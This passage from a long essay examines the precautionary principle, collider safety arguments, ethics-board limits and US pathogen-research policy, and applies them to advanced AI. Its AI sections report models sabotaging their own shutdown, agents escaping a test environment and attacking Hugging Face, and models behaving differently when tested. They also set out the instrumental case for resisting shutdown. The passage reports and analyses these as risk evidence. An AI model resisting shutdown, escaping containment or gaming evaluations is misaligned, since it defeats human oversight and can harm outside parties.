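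Gardiner's requirement that a threat be realistic can resolve this, but the choice then depends mostly on which threats count as realistic. If only the escape is realistic, the pandemic column disappears and maximin leads to abandoning the model. If only the pandemic is realistic, maximin leads to training the model without even isolating it. People who disagree about AI mostly disagree about which columns belong in the table, and maximin cannot settle that.

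### Whether the principle is coherent

Martin Peterson made a more fundamental objection in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2006). He interpreted the principle as a rule that we should choose the option less likely to end in catastrophe when the possible catastrophes are equally bad. He then proved that this rule is inconsistent with a few conditions that most decision theorists consider reasonable.

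The main conflict is with a condition about trade-offs. Suppose a safer policy lowers the chance of catastrophe but makes the ordinary outcomes worse. Under the trade-off condition, some reduction in the chance of catastrophe exactly balances the worse ordinary outcomes, so that we should be indifferent between the policies. Under Peterson's version of the principle, we can never be indifferent and must choose the safer policy, even if it only reduces the chance from 2 in a million to 1.99 in a million and costs a trillion dollars.

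Thomas Boyer-Kassem replied in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017) that Peterson's treatment of uncertainty is not general enough. He also doubted the trade-off condition, because some people think that no amount of ordinary benefit can be measured against a catastrophe. Finally, he argued that Peterson had misdescribed the principle. Peterson maintained his position in a reply published the same year.

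Boyer-Kassem's last point seems the strongest to me, at least as a defence of the law. Steel's version and the European one both require precautions to be proportionate, so neither requires every reduction in risk regardless of the burden. Peterson's proof is a good argument against giving catastrophe absolute priority. But he allowed that the principle might still be useful as a rule about evidence, such as one that shifts the burden of proof, and European law often uses it that way.

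### Applying the principle to advanced AI

Bengio and another group of colleagues explicitly invoked the precautionary principle in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They argued that companies are building AI agents that could permanently escape human control, and proposed an alternative, "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. Scientist AI resembles the isolation option in the table. If it works, it would preserve many of the benefits that Sunstein worries about losing, but nobody has shown that it can compete with agents.

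The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, is stricter. Its signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably. This puts the burden of proof on developers, as European law does for pesticides. A pesticide company can run the required studies, but there are no agreed tests for whether a superintelligent system is controllable. Without such tests, the prohibition would come close to demanding zero risk.

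Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued against drastic precautions in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread slowly, like electricity, and think that restricting it to a few companies would concentrate power and create single points of failure. They would rather strengthen society's ability to absorb accidents and misuse, which helps whether or not the pessimists are right. This is a sensible way to deal with contained incidents and many compensable disasters, but it offers less against a catastrophe from which even a well-prepared society could not recover.

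### Whether loss of control is more than conjecture

Under *Pfizer*, the argument about AI can be divided into steps, like the argument about bacteria, and there is laboratory evidence for some of the steps. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit, reported that several OpenAI models had sabotaged a program meant to shut them down. Critics can object that the tests were artificial, as Pfizer did about the experiments on rats.

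| Step | Virginiamycin in 1998 | Loss of control in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The dangerous trait exists | Resistant bacteria in treated animals | Agents that attack outsiders to learn how a test is scored |
| It can get out | Resistant bacteria in shop meat | Agents that left OpenAI's test environment |
| The next step happens in the laboratory | Resistance gene passes between strains in rats | Models sabotage their own shutdown |
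| The final harm | No known case | No known case |

Theory alone would probably fail the test. According to a well-known argument, a system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it could not achieve the goal afterwards. Before anyone had observed such behaviour, a judge could have called this an unverified assumption. The incidents and experiments now support part of the argument. *Alpharma* suggests that a regulator could use evidence about one company's models to restrict similar ones.

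The comparison is weaker at the final step. Doctors already knew what an untreatable infection was, and they had watched resistance to vancomycin spread. Nobody has seen an AI system resist every attempt to regain control of it, and the attack on Hugging Face does not show that one could. Bengio and colleagues judged in early 2026 that current systems were not yet capable of it. A regulator would not necessarily lose in court because of that judgment, since the Council won even though the committee on animal nutrition had said that there was no immediate risk.

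I think the evidence is enough to justify measures such as compulsory monitoring, or a delay until a company can show that its test environment holds, against a disaster that could be compensated. The evidence is less clearly sufficient for measures against a permanent loss of control, but a European court that looked only for manifest errors would probably accept that the risk was more than hypothetical. The court might defer less outside agriculture and health, where most of these precedents come from, and the result could depend on the powers that the EU's AI Act gives the Commission.

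A ban on training the most capable models would be harder to justify as proportionate. Pfizer lost one product, and farmers could raise animals without it. A regulator who stopped the development of advanced AI would have to examine much larger losses, including medical ones, and explain why no milder measure would be enough.

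## Particle colliders and the claim that an experiment could destroy the Earth

The European ban on virginiamycin rested on imperfect experiments, but researchers had observed several steps in the feared chain of events. Critics of particle colliders, by contrast, wanted to stop the machines because of disasters that most physicists considered impossible and of which nobody had observed any part. Their argument was still hard to dismiss, because the possible loss was the whole planet and nearly everyone qualified to estimate the risk wanted the experiments to go ahead.

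### Strange matter and black holes

A collider accelerates two beams of particles in opposite directions and makes them collide, so that physicists can study what comes out. In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which collides gold nuclei. Walter Wagner, who later sued over a different collider, wrote to *Scientific American* about the danger of black holes. The physicist Frank Wilczek tried to reassure readers, but he also mentioned a hypothetical object, the strangelet, and compared it to "ice-9", a fictional substance that freezes an ocean on contact. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, suggest that this reply started the scare.

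Ordinary atomic nuclei consist of two kinds of quark, called up and down. Strange matter would also contain strange quarks, and some theorists have suggested that it might be more stable than ordinary matter. A small lump of it is called a strangelet, and nobody has found one. If strangelets exist, they probably have a positive charge. A positive strangelet would attract electrons and remain harmlessly in whatever material it landed in. A negative one would attract a nucleus and might absorb it, become negative again and attract the next. Dar and colleagues describe how it could sink to the centre of the Earth and consume the planet, leaving a ball about 100 metres in radius.

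Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Jaffe, Busza and Wilczek, to review the danger. Their paper, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, listed four conditions for a disaster. Strange matter must be stable in bulk, very small lumps of it must last long enough to do harm, those lumps must be negatively charged, and a collision must be able to produce one. Theory weighed against each condition, and the physicists saw no reason to delay the collider.

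The other machine was the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, which collides protons at much higher energies. In 2001 theorists calculated that the LHC might create microscopic black holes if space has extra dimensions that strengthen gravity at tiny distances. Physicists expect such a black hole to evaporate almost at once by giving off Hawking radiation, though no experiment has been sensitive enough to observe this radiation directly. Critics feared that one might not evaporate, but stay inside the Earth and slowly absorb it.

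### The argument from cosmic rays

Cosmic rays, which are particles from space, constantly hit planets and stars, some with far more energy than any collider can supply. CERN's official review, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), calculated that collisions at least as energetic as the LHC's have happened on Earth about 30 billion trillion times. That is roughly 100,000 times as many as the LHC would produce in its planned lifetime. The Sun has been through the equivalent of the whole LHC programme about a billion times.

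The argument is simplest for a third feared event, in which a collision would shift empty space into a lower-energy state and the change would spread outwards at the speed of light. If collisions could cause this, cosmic-ray collisions would have caused it long ago.

The cosmic-ray argument is weaker for strangelets and black holes, because their speed matters. A cosmic ray hits a nearly stationary target, so anything it creates keeps moving at close to the speed of light. A strangelet moving that fast would probably break up, and a neutral black hole could pass straight through the Earth. In a collider the beams meet head-on, and the debris may be almost at rest. The Moon has survived billions of years of cosmic rays, which Jaffe and colleagues considered powerful evidence of safety. But if only colliders make slow strangelets, the Moon's survival is little evidence that those strangelets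 are harmless.

Dar and colleagues considered the rare head-on collisions between cosmic rays in space. A slow strangelet from such a collision would drift until it became part of a new star, and would then destroy the star in something like a supernova. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, which limits how often this can happen. The resulting bound on the risk from RHIC was 1 in 500 million per year, or 1 in 50 million over its planned ten years. Jaffe and colleagues reported that other critics had found a gap in this argument too. A strangelet that decayed after a fraction of a second would never reach a star, but might still last long enough to start a disaster on Earth.

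The main work on the risk from black holes is Giddings and Mangano (2008), *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*. They expected black holes to evaporate but assumed for their analysis that they do not. Most would begin with an electric charge, and a charged one made by a cosmic ray would stop inside the Earth or the Sun, both of which have survived. A neutral one could escape from the Earth but would stop inside a white dwarf or a neutron star, which are far denser.

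How fast a black hole in the Earth would grow depends on the distance below which extra dimensions affect gravity. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres, the Sun would die before the black hole could destroy the Earth. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers know to be at least a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so at least one argument applies whatever the distance. Where Giddings and Mangano were uncertain, they chose the assumptions least favourable to safety, such as the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest in the stars.

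### How small a risk is small enough

Dar and colleagues wrote that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent pointed out that this does not follow from their upper bound on the risk, which was 1 in 500 million per year. If the real risk were that high, a disaster would occur after 500 million years on average, and the chance of destroying the Earth within that time would be about 63 percent.

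Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied each upper bound on the risk by the world's population, then about 6 billion, to get the expected number of deaths if the risk were that high.

| Bound on the risk from ten years of RHIC | Where it comes from | Expected deaths at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | Jaffe and colleagues, first version, most cautious assumptions | 600,000 |
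| 1 in 100,000 | The same, revised version | 60,000 |
| 1 in 500,000 | Dar and colleagues, slow destruction of the Earth | 12,000 |
| 1 in 50 million | Dar and colleagues, main result | 120 |
| 1 in 50 billion | Jaffe and colleagues, revised version, least cautious assumptions | 0.12 |

The first version of the RHIC review said that even the 1-in-10,000 bound left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, the reviewers removed the phrase, tightened their calculation by a factor of ten and wrote that they were not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. Kent understood that the American government had authorised the experiments based partly on the first version, and he knew of no attempt to renew the authorisation.

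He doubted that anyone would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. The target in British nuclear waste policy is a yearly risk below 1 in a million for an accident that might kill about five people. An equally strict limit on the risk of killing everyone would be about 1 in a million billion per year, and far lower if future generations count.

Alvaro de Rújula, one of the three physicists behind the supernova bound, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply such a bound by the world's population. Other physicists compared the bounds with the risk from asteroids. Kent put the risk of an impact that would wipe out humanity at between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100 million per year, but replied that a natural risk nobody chose does not justify adding an avoidable one. He gave more weight to the objection that he had left out the benefits of physics, which might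 include discoveries that save lives. But a regulator who relies on those benefits is claiming that the risk is worth taking, whereas the laboratories had told the public that it was negligible.

Kent was right that the bounds alone were not reassuring, but they are only upper limits, and the true risk is zero if current theory is correct. Jaffe and colleagues said that they relied mainly on theory and treated the cosmic-ray evidence as extra support. The remaining doubt is whether the theory, or the way they applied it, could be wrong.

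### The chance that the argument is wrong

A calculated risk is only as reliable as the calculation. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then the probability of catastrophe is:

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

A safety report supplies only P(X given A), the risk if its argument is sound. Suppose that this is 1 in a billion, that the argument has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and that a flawed argument would leave a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe:

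(0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001, or 1 in a million.

The total is a thousand times higher than the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake, so making the report's figure even smaller would barely change the total. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano told an audience in Oxford that the probability of a black-hole disaster was less than 1 in 10 to the power of 40. Nobody can be that sure they have made no mistake.

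Serious mistakes are not rare. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the supernova calculation, and a 1-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3 percent chance of an error somewhere. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield 4 to 8 megatons. They had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium, so the bomb yielded 15 megatons, and a Japanese fisherman died from the fallout.

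The debate about colliders also produced errors. In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. They corrected for this and put the risk at less than 1 in a trillion per year. Kent replied, in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, that their correction contained a fundamental error. Kent's own paper had misstated the reviewers' original bound as 1 in 5,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, and he did not correct it until 2015.

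Ord and colleagues applied the formula to the LHC. If society would accept no more than 1,000 expected deaths, the chance of a disaster that kills all 6.5 billion people must stay below about 1 in 6.5 million. Even if the safety argument had only a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent. They thought it too bold to assume a figure that low without further argument, and concluded that CERN's review should not settle the question of the LHC's safety.

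This is the weakest part of their case. A mistake about how fast black holes grow would not make it more likely that space has extra dimensions, that the LHC can create black holes or that they fail to evaporate. If the chance of disaster is 1 in a billion even when the safety argument is flawed, the total in the first example falls back to 1 in a billion. The result depends heavily on the chance of disaster given a flawed argument, which is an estimate of Knight's third kind, made without a set of similar cases.

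Some critics objected that the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will end the world. Ord and colleagues answered that without a plausible mechanism, refusing to drop the pencil is just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out. This reply is sensible, but it still requires someone to decide which mechanisms are plausible, which is another threshold test.

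### Several arguments at once

The chance of a hidden flaw never falls to zero, but a second, independent argument for the same conclusion reduces it. Suppose each argument has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed. The chance that both are flawed is then 1 in a million. If the chance of disaster when both are flawed is 1 in 1,000, the possibility of flaws adds 1 in a billion to the risk, compared with 1 in a million with only one argument.

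Arguments are seldom fully independent. If the second argument has a 1-in-10 chance of failing whenever the first does, because both rely on the same data or theory, the added risk is 1 in 10 million. Kent warned about this in the case of RHIC, where the cosmic-ray bounds relied on some of the same assumptions as the theory they were meant to support.

Ord and colleagues praised Giddings and Mangano for combining arguments. A dangerous black hole would have to avoid evaporating, lose its electric charge and grow quickly without having destroyed any dense stars. Evaporation and the loss of charge depend on similar quantum principles. This overlap helps because, if those principles are wrong, a black hole might survive but would probably also keep its charge, and cosmic rays would have left charged black holes inside the Earth and the Sun, which have survived. The argument from dense stars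 uses different evidence and avoids Tegmark and Bostrom's problem, because we would still be here to notice if distant white dwarfs had disappeared.

Together, these arguments make a disaster at the LHC extremely implausible, even though nobody can reliably estimate its probability.

### The lawsuits

In 2008 Wagner and Luis Sancho sued the American government in Hawaii. CERN itself was beyond their legal reach, so they argued that the government, which had helped pay for the LHC, owed the public an environmental impact statement. Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case because the American role was too small to bring the project under the National Environmental Policy Act, but she wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists".

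The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal on a different ground in *Luis Sancho v. US Department of Energy* (2010). To sue in federal court, a plaintiff needs standing, which requires showing an actual or credibly threatened injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. Wagner had alleged only "potential adverse consequences", and the judges held that "speculative fear of future harm" is not an injury. They added that the United States was only an observer on CERN's council, so an order against it would not have stopped the collider. The opinion is unpublished and does not bind later courts.

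Four years earlier, the same court had refused to let nuclear regulators ignore terrorism at Diablo Canyon just because they could not estimate its probability. The difference is easier to understand given that the regulators were already preparing nuclear plants for attacks, while no official body took a black-hole disaster seriously.

European courts also turned down challenges to the LHC. A Swiss court dismissed a lawsuit because a treaty gives CERN immunity, and the European Court of Human Rights rejected a request for an emergency order in a short e-mail that gave no reasons. In February 2010 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court refused to hear a complaint from a woman who wanted the government to use its membership of CERN to prevent the LHC from running at full power. The court held that general distrust of the laws of physics was not enough. However large the alleged disaster, she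 had to explain how the experiment could cause it, the court said, because otherwise anyone could block any research by predicting a catastrophe.

The German reasoning works well against invented dangers, but less well when the danger comes from something the experts have overlooked, because the complainant then has to find a mistake they missed.

### Examining the reviewers

Judges who cannot follow the physics can still examine the people who vouch for it. That is the proposal of the American law professor Eric Johnson, in *The Black Hole Case* (2009). He wanted courts to consider whether a safety assessment is likely to be wrong, and suggested four things to look at:

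- The theory may be too new or change too fast to rely on. Physicists first said that colliders were too weak to make black holes, then that black holes would evaporate, and then that white dwarfs proved them harmless.
- The work may contain ordinary mistakes, which are likelier in a long argument with many assumptions. The final argument depended on eight white dwarfs, and the data for five of them came from a single paper.
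- The group may discourage doubt. At a talk at CERN, John Ellis asked whether anyone in the audience thought that black holes would be stable, then joked that he was holding a laser.
- The reviewers may gain from a favourable result. Four of the five authors of CERN's 2008 review worked at CERN, and one of them, Mangano, had also co-written the paper on which it mainly relied.

Johnson remarked that it would be a scandal if a drug company approved its own product this way. Competition may have added to the pressure. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes that a delay at RHIC could have benefited CERN.

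Johnson cited, as a legal basis for stopping a collider, a 1946 case in which a railway feared that a coal mine beneath a Kentucky mountainside would cause a landslide. The trial judge thought a deadly landslide too improbable to justify an injunction, but the appeals court reversed him, writing that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". Landslides were a familiar danger, however, and experts disagreed in court about the risk of this one.

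Johnson anticipated that scientists might think it unfair to lose in court because of errors that nobody has identified. He answered that the complaint is reasonable in a seminar, but not when other people bear the risk. He also recognised that general scepticism about science would let objectors halt any experiment too complicated for a judge to understand, and that courts would therefore need reasons to doubt the particular assessment.

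His evidence is not always strong. He describes the argument from evaporation as abandoned, but Ellis and colleagues still used it in 2008 and added others in case it failed, as careful reviewers should. More seriously, bias and groupthink are reasons to trust a report less, but they do not make the experiment dangerous. A judge who applied the four tests strictly might stop a safe machine because its reviewers were insiders, even though insiders are often the only people who understand a specialised field.

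Johnson thought the odds of disaster very slim and took no position on whether a court should stop the LHC. The tests are better suited to deciding whether a laboratory must get a second opinion. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), Kent had suggested that one team make the case for safety and another look for flaws in it. He later added that society should agree on an acceptable risk before an experiment is ready, and that experts with no stake in the experiment should take part. These measures would cost little compared with a collider.

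### No natural record for AI

Cosmic rays were reassuring because they had already produced enormous numbers of collisions more energetic than the planned ones. This remains true of larger machines. *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production* (Sokolov and Pshirkov, 2016) again used white dwarfs and neutron stars to test the safety of a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy.

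AI developers have no such natural record showing that systems more capable than their next model leave the world intact. Relying on the record of earlier models instead is like arguing that a collider must be safe because weaker colliders were, since developers expect each new model to do things that its predecessors could not.

| | Colliders | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Natural precedents | Vast numbers, many at higher energies | None |
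| Relevant theory | Well-tested laws that count against each feared event | No theory that reliably predicts what a trained model will do |
| Evidence for early steps | None | Agents that escaped from OpenAI's tests, models that sabotaged their own shutdown |
| Experts' estimates of disaster | Zero or negligible, with few exceptions | From negligible to about 25 percent |

People sometimes dismiss warnings about AI as "Pascal's mugging", in which someone demands a sacrifice by describing a harm so enormous that even a tiny probability of it seems to matter. That objection was fair for warnings about colliders, but *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that it does not apply to AI, because the probabilities people claim are "very far from tiny". High estimates can be as unfounded as low ones, but with them the case for a precaution does not depend on multiplying a minute probability by an astronomical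 loss.

The formula for flawed arguments matters most when a developer claims that the risk is very low. Suppose that a developer's tests put the chance of a 10-trillion-dollar loss at 1 in a million. On that figure, the 50-million-dollar precaution from the earlier example is not worth buying. Now suppose that the tests have a 1 percent chance of being misleading, perhaps because the model behaves differently when it detects a test, and that a misleading test would leave a 5 percent chance of disaster:

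0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000.

The precaution is then worth a hundred times its cost. The 1 percent and the 5 percent are guesses, as they were for the LHC, but it is harder to argue here that they should be close to zero. If one safety argument failed, physicists could still rely on tested physical laws and the survival of old stars. An AI developer whose tests fail has to rely on monitoring and containment, and OpenAI's monitoring did not stop the attack on Hugging Face.

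Johnson's tests are also easier to apply to AI. A judge can compare what a developer promised with what its agents did, and ask whether outsiders had enough time and access to check. AI companies don't have CERN's treaty immunity. Someone exposed to a break-in like the one at Hugging Face could point to a real break-in as evidence of a credible threat of another. Someone who sued in federal court over a permanent loss of control, without alleging any smaller injury, would probably still face the Ninth Circuit's objection that the fear is speculative.

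## Research ethics boards and the oversight of pathogen research

Brookhaven and CERN chose the physicists who reviewed the safety of their colliders. Research on human beings usually needs a committee's permission, but under American regulations these committees are supposed to ignore much of what a study might do to people who aren't in it. The US government added a separate review for experiments that could start a pandemic, and has rewritten it several times since a 2011 dispute about influenza research.

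### What a review board may consider

An institutional review board is a committee, usually at a university or hospital, that reviews research on people before it begins. Congress required boards for much federally funded research in 1974, two years after journalists revealed that government doctors in Tuskegee, Alabama, had left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated to see how the disease progressed. A board has at least five members, including a nonscientist and someone from outside the institution. Members read the study plan and consent form, check that the researchers have kept the risks to participants low, and approve the study, ask for changes or refuse it.

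Most boards work under the Common Rule, a regulation shared by about twenty federal agencies that covers research they conduct or pay for. The Food and Drug Administration applies similar rules to drug trials, regardless of who pays for them. Under section 46.111, a board must decide whether the risks to participants are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits and the importance of the knowledge. Under the next part of the section, which appears in PRIMR's *AI and the "downstream" risks of research*, boards should not consider the "possible long-range effects" of applying what a study discovers. The regulation gives effects on public policy as an example.

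Suppose researchers want to know whether patients skip treatment when they have to pay part of the cost. A board would consider whether participants might fall ill, but not whether a legislature might use the results to cut health benefits for millions of people.

Elisa Hurley wrote the article when she headed PRIM&R, an association of research ethics professionals. She gives two traditional reasons for tolerating the risk that someone will misuse research. Scientists should be free to ask the questions they want, and peer review will weed out bad work. A reader who commented on the article's second part gave a third reason. At a meeting a few years earlier, the reader had realised that some board staff would regard research supporting gun control as harmful. If they had the power to consider such effects, they could block a study because they disliked its probable findings.

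Boards would also be bad at this kind of forecasting. Their members can judge whether a blood test is safe, but they have no special knowledge of what other people will do with a discovery in twenty years. Someone could always imagine a further misuse, just as someone could always imagine a worse outcome in worst-case analysis under the National Environmental Policy Act.

The main objection is that the rule lets a board count the benefits of research to people outside the study but not the harms to them, even though research may help or harm everyone. A committee that advises HHS, the federal health department, pointed this out in July 2022. Hurley's example is a 2017 study that claimed to recognise people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. A board could count the study's contribution to knowledge as a benefit, but could not consider the risk that a repressive government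 would use the technique.

The reader who raised gun control proposed a way around the clause, arguing that a board has to assess the importance of the knowledge, and that knowledge people will mostly use to hurt others could have negative importance. However, the committee advising HHS expected most boards to read the clause as preventing them from considering even harms to groups, such as profiling.

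The clause covers only the effects of applying what researchers learn, which makes it narrower than its critics sometimes suggest. It does not exclude accidents such as a virus escaping during an experiment or an AI agent breaking out of a test, because these do damage whether or not anyone applies the results. But the same section requires boards to weigh "risks to subjects", and the people harmed in such accidents are not subjects of the study. Repealing the clause would therefore not be enough to bring these accidents before a board.

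Most AI research never reaches an ethics board. The Common Rule applies only when researchers study living people by interacting with them or by using private information that identifies them. The committee found that AI developers often use data that are public or stripped of names, which exempts their work from review. If a board did review such a project, it would probably judge the risk to the people in the data to be minimal.

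### Stanford's experiment

*Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) describes an attempt to review the risks that ordinary boards leave out. Stanford researchers applying for grants from the university's AI institute had to add a short statement about their project's main risks to society and how they would reduce them. The institute first chose which proposals to fund on scientific merit. A panel from nine fields, including computer science, medicine, history and philosophy, then read the statements and sent comments. The institute released the money only after the researchers had completed the process.

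Stanford's panel deliberately reviewed projects early enough to suggest a new collaborator or a different way of testing the system. AI conferences had begun to require authors to discuss the effects of their work, but only after the work was finished. In one illustration, researchers want to build an AI system that helps students stay in education. They notice that it might concentrate on the students who are easiest to keep, so they bring in a specialist on marginalised communities and test whether the system works equally well for different groups.

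The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. It sent all the large ones and 29 percent of the smaller ones back to the researchers for at least one round of discussion. In a survey afterwards, 58 percent of the researchers who responded said the process had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again. They also wanted more help thinking about the risks.

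These results show that researchers will tolerate such a review, which had been in doubt. They are weaker evidence that it prevents harm. The survey recorded researchers' opinions of a process run by colleagues who could delay their funding, and nobody compared the projects with similar ones that had not been reviewed. The panel most often raised harms to minority groups, the choice of people to consult, misuse, and gaps in the data. Apart from misuse, these were mostly problems that AI systems had already caused, so the first year did little to test whether a panel can recognise an unprecedented catastrophe.

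Bernstein and colleagues did not expect to eliminate every bad effect, and they expected the panel to recommend rejecting a proposal only rarely. The review also depended entirely on the grant, so a researcher with other funding could ignore it.

### From the influenza dispute to the funding ban

Pathogen researchers faced a review of risks to the public much earlier. In 2011 news spread that Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin, both with American government funding, had made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it very rarely spread between people. The researchers wanted to find out whether it could cause a pandemic, and critics feared that the work had made one more likely.

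A government advisory board asked two journals to leave details out of two papers, then changed its mind after seeing revised versions. Both papers appeared in 2012. Researchers voluntarily paused similar work until January 2013. In February 2013, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*, the government published two documents with new policies for certain pathogens, including H5N1.

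In the summer of 2014, federal officials disclosed that government laboratories might have exposed dozens of staff to live anthrax, had shipped a flu sample contaminated with H5N1, and had forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. In October the White House stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. Officials often called these experiments "gain-of-function" research because they give a pathogen a new or stronger property. The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department adopted a framework for reviewing such experiments one by one.

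That framework depended on researchers and their funders recognising which experiments needed review. In 2022 a group at Boston University combined parts of the original Covid strain and the Omicron variant and tested the result on mice. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, rebuked the university for not asking permission. Genetic Literacy Project's *COVID research transparency* (2022) points out that the new virus was less lethal than the original strain. But it was more lethal to the mice than Omicron. So whether the experiment had made a virus more dangerous depended on which virus was used for comparison, much as the result in a negligence case can depend on how a judge describes the accident.

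A broader policy followed in May 2024. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who had campaigned for stricter controls for years, gave it an A minus. He told the *New York Times* that it was clearer than the old guidance, but that the public would learn too little about which experiments the government had approved (Zimmer and Mueller 2024). The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, telling agencies to suspend dangerous gain-of-function research and ordering a replacement policy within 120 days.

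The deadline passed without a new policy. Reason (2025) quoted Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, as saying he was very disappointed. The White House issued the policy on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

| Policy | Agents covered | What triggers it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 pause | Influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | Researchers can reasonably anticipate a virus that harms mammals more or spreads better between them through the air | No new federal funding |
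| 2017 framework | Pathogens likely to spread uncontrollably and cause serious illness | Researchers can reasonably anticipate creating, transferring or using an enhanced version | Department reviews the project before funding it |
| 2024 policy | Pathogens that might gain pandemic potential, and a longer list of dangerous agents | Researchers can reasonably anticipate a listed outcome | Institution and funding agency review the project |
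| 2026 policy | Any biological agent that can cause harm | The work seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of a listed outcome, and could seriously harm society | No federal funding |

The full text (United States Government, 2026) lists seven outcomes, including making an agent more harmful or more transmissible, helping it resist vaccines or drugs, and recreating an extinct one. If a project might lead to one of these outcomes but is not clearly banned, a new independent board must review it and confirm that the ban does not apply. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

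Some people who wanted tighter control are unsure about the result. Lipsitch said that agencies could implement the policy anywhere from too permissively to too restrictively, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. ASM (2026), a microbiologists' organisation formerly called the American Society for Microbiology, objected that shutting down such broad categories of research would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer told CIDRAP that the country should spend money on safer facilities and training instead (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

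The 2025 suspensions support the complaint about breadth. They stopped 40 projects, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps potentially dangerous projects on hold until NIH sets its own requirements. Agencies had until 17 November to issue guidance, although another passage in the policy gives them until January. In mid-November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, still listed the projects as paused and showed no guidance from NIH.

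### What researchers can anticipate

For years, review depended mainly on whether a dangerous result could be "reasonably anticipated", but the 2017 framework did not say how likely that result had to be. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised the health department for this in 2023. The 2024 policy defined the phrase to cover outcomes that scientists with relevant expertise would expect with a "non-trivial likelihood". Scientists did not have to be confident that an outcome would happen, but the definition excluded those they considered technically possible but highly unlikely.

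The 2026 policy attaches the same definition to a different phrase, "has the potential". This has not removed the confusion, because the policy uses yet another phrase, "could potentially result", to describe research that needs independent review. The policy also does not define the "substantial risk" that leads to a ban.

The threshold excludes highly unlikely events, but it applies to the likelihood that an experiment will produce the dangerous property, not the likelihood that it will cause a pandemic. If it applied to pandemics, it would exclude almost any single experiment. When a researcher sets out to make a virus spread better, experts will probably expect some success, and it is then enough that the virus "could" seriously harm society. Reviewers therefore don't need to know how often laboratory workers infect themselves or how far the infection would travel. This test avoids much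 of the problem with the Hand formula, which needs a probability for the disaster itself.

A review based on the results researchers expect still misses surprises. In 2001 Australian scientists who were trying to make a contraceptive vaccine for mice reported that their altered mousepox virus had killed mice, including many that had been vaccinated against mousepox. They had not expected this, so such a review would have let the experiment through. The 2026 policy addresses these cases by requiring researchers who find that they may have produced a banned outcome to stop at once and tell the funding agency within 24 hours.

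Researchers also make the first assessment themselves, and they have an interest in deciding that their work is harmless. The independent board may audit up to a quarter of these decisions each year. That should discourage false statements, but an honest researcher can miss a danger that colleagues in the same field also miss. Because the policy concerns changes to pathogens, it does not ban collecting unaltered viruses from wild animals and keeping them in a laboratory, where a worker could catch one.

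### Two estimates of the same risk

The policy's drafters had good reason to avoid estimating the chance of a pandemic. Lipsitch and Tom Inglesby, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, tried to estimate it in a 2014 article calling for a moratorium. They multiplied the chance that a laboratory worker gets infected by the chance that the infection spreads around the world.

They based the first number on reports from American high-security laboratories, where workers had caught four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years. A laboratory-year is one laboratory operating for one year.

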